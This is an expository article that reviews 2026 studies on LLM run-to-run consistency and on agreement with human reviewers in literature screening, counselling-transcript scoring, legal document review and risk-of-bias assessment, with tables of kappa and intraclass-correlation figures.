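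Abstract screening is a simpler task, and several recent studies have repeated it with identical instructions. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) covers 1,131 records screened for a review of what people's gaze means to others. *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews* (Shin, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 165 records about infections after joint replacement, then repeated the screening three weeks later. The kappas below, calculated from the published counts, compare each model with itself.

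| Model | Records | Same decision both times | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1,131 | 92% | about 0.83 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 165 | 95% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 165 | 93% | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 165 | 75% | 0.43 |

GPT-5 Pro repeated more of its decisions than GPT-5.4 but had a lower kappa, because it included only about a tenth of the records it reviewed, and kappa tends to be lower when one label is rare.

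GPT-5 excluded 32 records only in the second round and 9 only in the first. Independent noise would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand tries. OpenAI may have updated the service in the weeks between rounds, but there was no immediate rerun for comparison.

Here too, runs with equal totals differed in their individual decisions. Each GPT-5.4 run found about 261 of the 316 studies that later proved eligible, or 83%, as did the review's lead author and a team of four trained assistants. But 29 eligible studies appeared in only one of the two GPT-5.4 runs, so together the runs found about 275, or 87%. Both percentages overstate the share of eligible studies found, because nobody checked the full text of records that every workflow feeding the review had rejected.

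A model can be consistent between runs because it gives every document the same label. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026) had 12 models, now old, screen 518 papers for two software engineering reviews, five times each at temperature zero. On one review, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model both scored exactly 61.1% in every run. Two unrelated models are unlikely to match so exactly if they judge each paper on its content, so both probably gave every paper the same label. GPT-4o was the most accurate on that review, averaging 83%, but its accuracy varied between runs by a standard deviation of 2.7 points.

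Two smaller tests found few changes in decisions between runs. In *Reproducibility of AI Recommendations During Title-Abstract Screening* (2026), a conference abstract, three of five runs made the same decision on every record, and the other two differed on a small proportion. In *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, GPT-4o never changed an include-or-exclude decision on 50 random records. Random records are mostly clear exclusions, so this result is weak evidence of consistency on borderline ones.

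Neither Figalová and colleagues nor Shin and colleagues had a person screen the same records twice, so neither study has a human figure to compare with its rerun figures. Agreement between models, however, can be compared with agreement between people. Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026), in *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, report that different models screening the same abstracts reached alphas of 0.42 to 0.73 in two earlier studies. They remark that alphas in this range between human reviewers would probably lead to more training.

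They propose accepting a label only if all three models choose it, and sending the remaining abstracts to a person. Across six sets of abstracts, the models were unanimous on 57 to 85%. On those abstracts, alpha between the models and people was 0.62 to 0.94, compared with 0.41 to 0.83 for a majority vote on the full sets. But the rule does not improve any of the labels it accepts, because a majority vote would have chosen the same ones. The gain comes entirely from sending the harder abstracts to people, which is sensible as long as the models do not share a mistake on the abstracts where they agree.

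### When relevance is a matter of judgement

Agreement was much lower on how useful a paper would be. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT, Claude and two researchers rated 280 papers about changes in food systems from one to three stars. Kappa was 0.31 between the two researchers, −0.01 between one of them and ChatGPT, and 0.17 between the other and Claude.

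Lahlou and colleagues infer that people and models judge relevance by different criteria. That may be right, but the people also had the advantage of belonging to the same project and having discussed what made a good paper, including its originality. The study doesn't report agreement for the other two person-model pairs or between the models, so it cannot show whether the models shared a standard of their own. The people's ratings weren't fully independent of AI either, because they dismissed some papers after reading only the abstract and an AI-written summary.

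The 280 papers had already passed a first selection for relevance, so there was less real variation among them to agree on. The people chose 31 papers as the most important, and Claude's top 31 included six of them. Two random selections of 31 would share three or four on average.

The figures can be quite different when the question is more concrete. In the toxicology review *A Scoping Review of Neurotoxic and Behavioral Outcomes*, two people and ChatGPT screened titles and abstracts for studies of rodents exposed to certain industrial chemicals after weaning. Fleiss' kappa for the three was 0.73. The two people still agreed best with each other at this stage, but when the three screened the studies' methods, the best agreement was between one of the people and ChatGPT.

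### Fifteen experts and four models on counselling transcripts

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports the widest gap between human and model consistency. The documents were 18 complete counselling sessions in Japanese, with AI playing both counsellor and client. Fifteen counselling experts scored them from 1 to 5 on five scales, with eight to ten experts per session. Four recent models scored every session three times. The scales came from motivational interviewing, a method in which the counsellor draws out the client's own reasons for change. The figures below are intraclass correlations for a single rating.

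| Scale | Between experts | Between reruns of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging talk of change | 0.20 | 0.85 to 0.96 |
| Partnership | 0.26 | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 0.84 to 0.93 |
| Overall quality | 0.25 | 0.51 to 0.82 |
| Softening resistance to change | 0.03 | 0.33 to 0.66 |

The middle column compares different people, and the experts in the first row were not asked to score the sessions again. Their agreement with themselves on that scale could therefore be anywhere from about 0.20 to almost perfect, so the row does not prove that models are four times as consistent as experts.

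A model's score from one run is a good guide to its score on the next for most of these scales, whereas experts' scores agree poorly with each other. A service that relies on a single expert per session would therefore get quite different scores if it used a different expert. Averaging the scores of nine experts would raise reliability on the first scale from 0.20 to about 0.69, according to the Spearman–Brown formula.

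The last row shows that reliability also depends on the documents. The simulated clients showed little resistance, so the counsellors had few chances to soften it. This left little to judge, so both experts and models gave unstable scores.

Repeatable scores did not guarantee good judgement. GPT-4-turbo played the counsellor in 12 of the sessions, six with a minimal prompt and six with a structured one. The table shows average scores for overall quality.

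| Rater | Minimal prompt | Structured prompt | Rerun correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | not measured |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 0.82 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 0.51 |

The experts clearly preferred the structured sessions. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 preferred the others, and Opus 4.8 saw almost no difference. Only Gemini, whose ratings were the least repeatable of the four on this scale, leaned the same way as the experts. Six sessions of each kind are too few to rank the models, but enough to show that a model can repeat a preference that experts reject. According to Kiuchi and colleagues, the models often rewarded a respectful tone and quick planning where experts saw shallow reflection and premature advice.

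### Responsive documents in a lawsuit

In litigation, reviewers follow a protocol written by the lawyers to mark each document as responsive or not. Recall is the share of all responsive documents that the review found, and precision is the share of documents marked responsive that were marked correctly. If 10,000 of 100,000 emails are responsive and a model marks 12,000 as responsive, 8,000 of them correctly, its recall is 80% and its precision is 67%.

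Neither figure measures consistency. Two runs that each find 8,000 of the 10,000 responsive emails might find the same 8,000, or they might share as few as 6,000. Lawyers usually estimate recall by checking a random sample, and the estimate would be about the same for both runs.

Abstract screening is the closest task to legal document review with rerun data. In the study by Figalová and colleagues, 9% of the eligible records appeared in only one of two identical runs. At that rate, two runs on this lawsuit would have the same recall but differ on about 900 responsive emails. The rate could be much lower for a request that names a contract and a date, or higher for a request for everything "relating to" a business strategy.

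Disclosing a single privileged document can do harm even when the reviewer's average accuracy is high. If a model has a 99% chance of recognising each of 1,000 privileged emails on any run, it will release about ten, and a second run might release a different ten. Withholding every email that either run flags would cut the expected number released to 0.1, but only if the two runs' errors are independent.

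Researchers can therefore measure the "unwavering consistency" that Tredennick, a vendor of such software, claims for models. No published study appears to have done so by rerunning a model, or rewording its protocol, on the documents of a real lawsuit. In the screening results, two runs of the same model made different decisions, which weighs against Tredennick's argument that identical copies of a model will decide alike.

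A closed case would make a good test. Lawyers could take a random sample of its documents, add extra responsive and privileged ones, and run a model on them several times, using the original protocol and rewordings that the supervising lawyer accepts as equivalent. Two lawyers would review the same sample, and some of it twice, to provide human baselines. The results should include the number of documents whose label changed.

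### Do explicit criteria make reviews more consistent?

The best evidence comes from comparing domains within one study, because the reviewer and the documents stay the same. Lai and colleagues translated the RoB 2 decision trees into logical rules for the model. Its two assessments reached a kappa of 0.86 for randomisation, which articles tend to describe in standard terms, but only 0.39 for deviations from the intended treatment. For deviations, the model first had to classify the trial as measuring the effect of being assigned a treatment or of following it. Articles often leave this unclear, and a different classification can change the rest of the assessment in that domain.

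People also agree poorly on this domain. Gandhi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Minozzi and colleagues in which experienced reviewers reached an agreement of only 0.04 on it and 0.16 on the overall verdict. A written rule seems to help both people and models much more when the document states the answer than when they have to infer it.

More rules do not necessarily produce more agreement. RoB 2 sets out the reasoning behind a judgment in far more detail than RoB 1, yet three of the four models that Nyrhi and colleagues tested were less consistent with themselves when using RoB 2. Each extra question gives a model another chance to answer differently, but the two tools also covered different trials, so the difference may partly reflect the documents. For people, guidance on applying the rules may help more than the rules alone. Minozzi and colleagues reported in a 2022 follow-up that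 reviewers became more reliable with RoB 2 when they had instructions for implementing it.

Comparisons across studies are harder to trust. The kappas of Lai and colleagues are mostly higher than those of Nyrhi and colleagues, but Lai and colleagues merged "some concerns" with "high risk", and two labels leave fewer ways to disagree than three. The higher kappas therefore may not show the value of writing the decision trees into the prompt.

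The choice of coefficient also makes agreement hard to interpret in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026). Different models agreed more on exclusion criteria (average AC1 of 0.87) than on inclusion criteria (0.78). This gap doesn't show that concrete wording increased agreement, although exclusion criteria are often concrete, such as a paper's language or length. Many exclusion criteria apply to few papers, and AC1 is high for rare labels even without real agreement.

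A detailed scoring scheme can also look more or less reliable depending on whether the statistic counts near misses as partial agreement. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, models scored short clinical summaries five times with a rubric that allowed only two or three scores per item. Every intraclass correlation was at least 0.88, but Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.32 to 1.00.

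Explicit criteria can also make a model consistently wrong. In Lai and colleagues' study, the model repeated its own judgements best on randomisation, but it also matched Cochrane's reviewers least in that domain, at 62% in both rounds. It tended to raise "some concerns" if an article lacked the phrase "allocation concealment", while the reviewers accepted indirect evidence such as "centralized randomization". Looking for a phrase is easy to repeat, so the high rerun kappa did not reveal the error.
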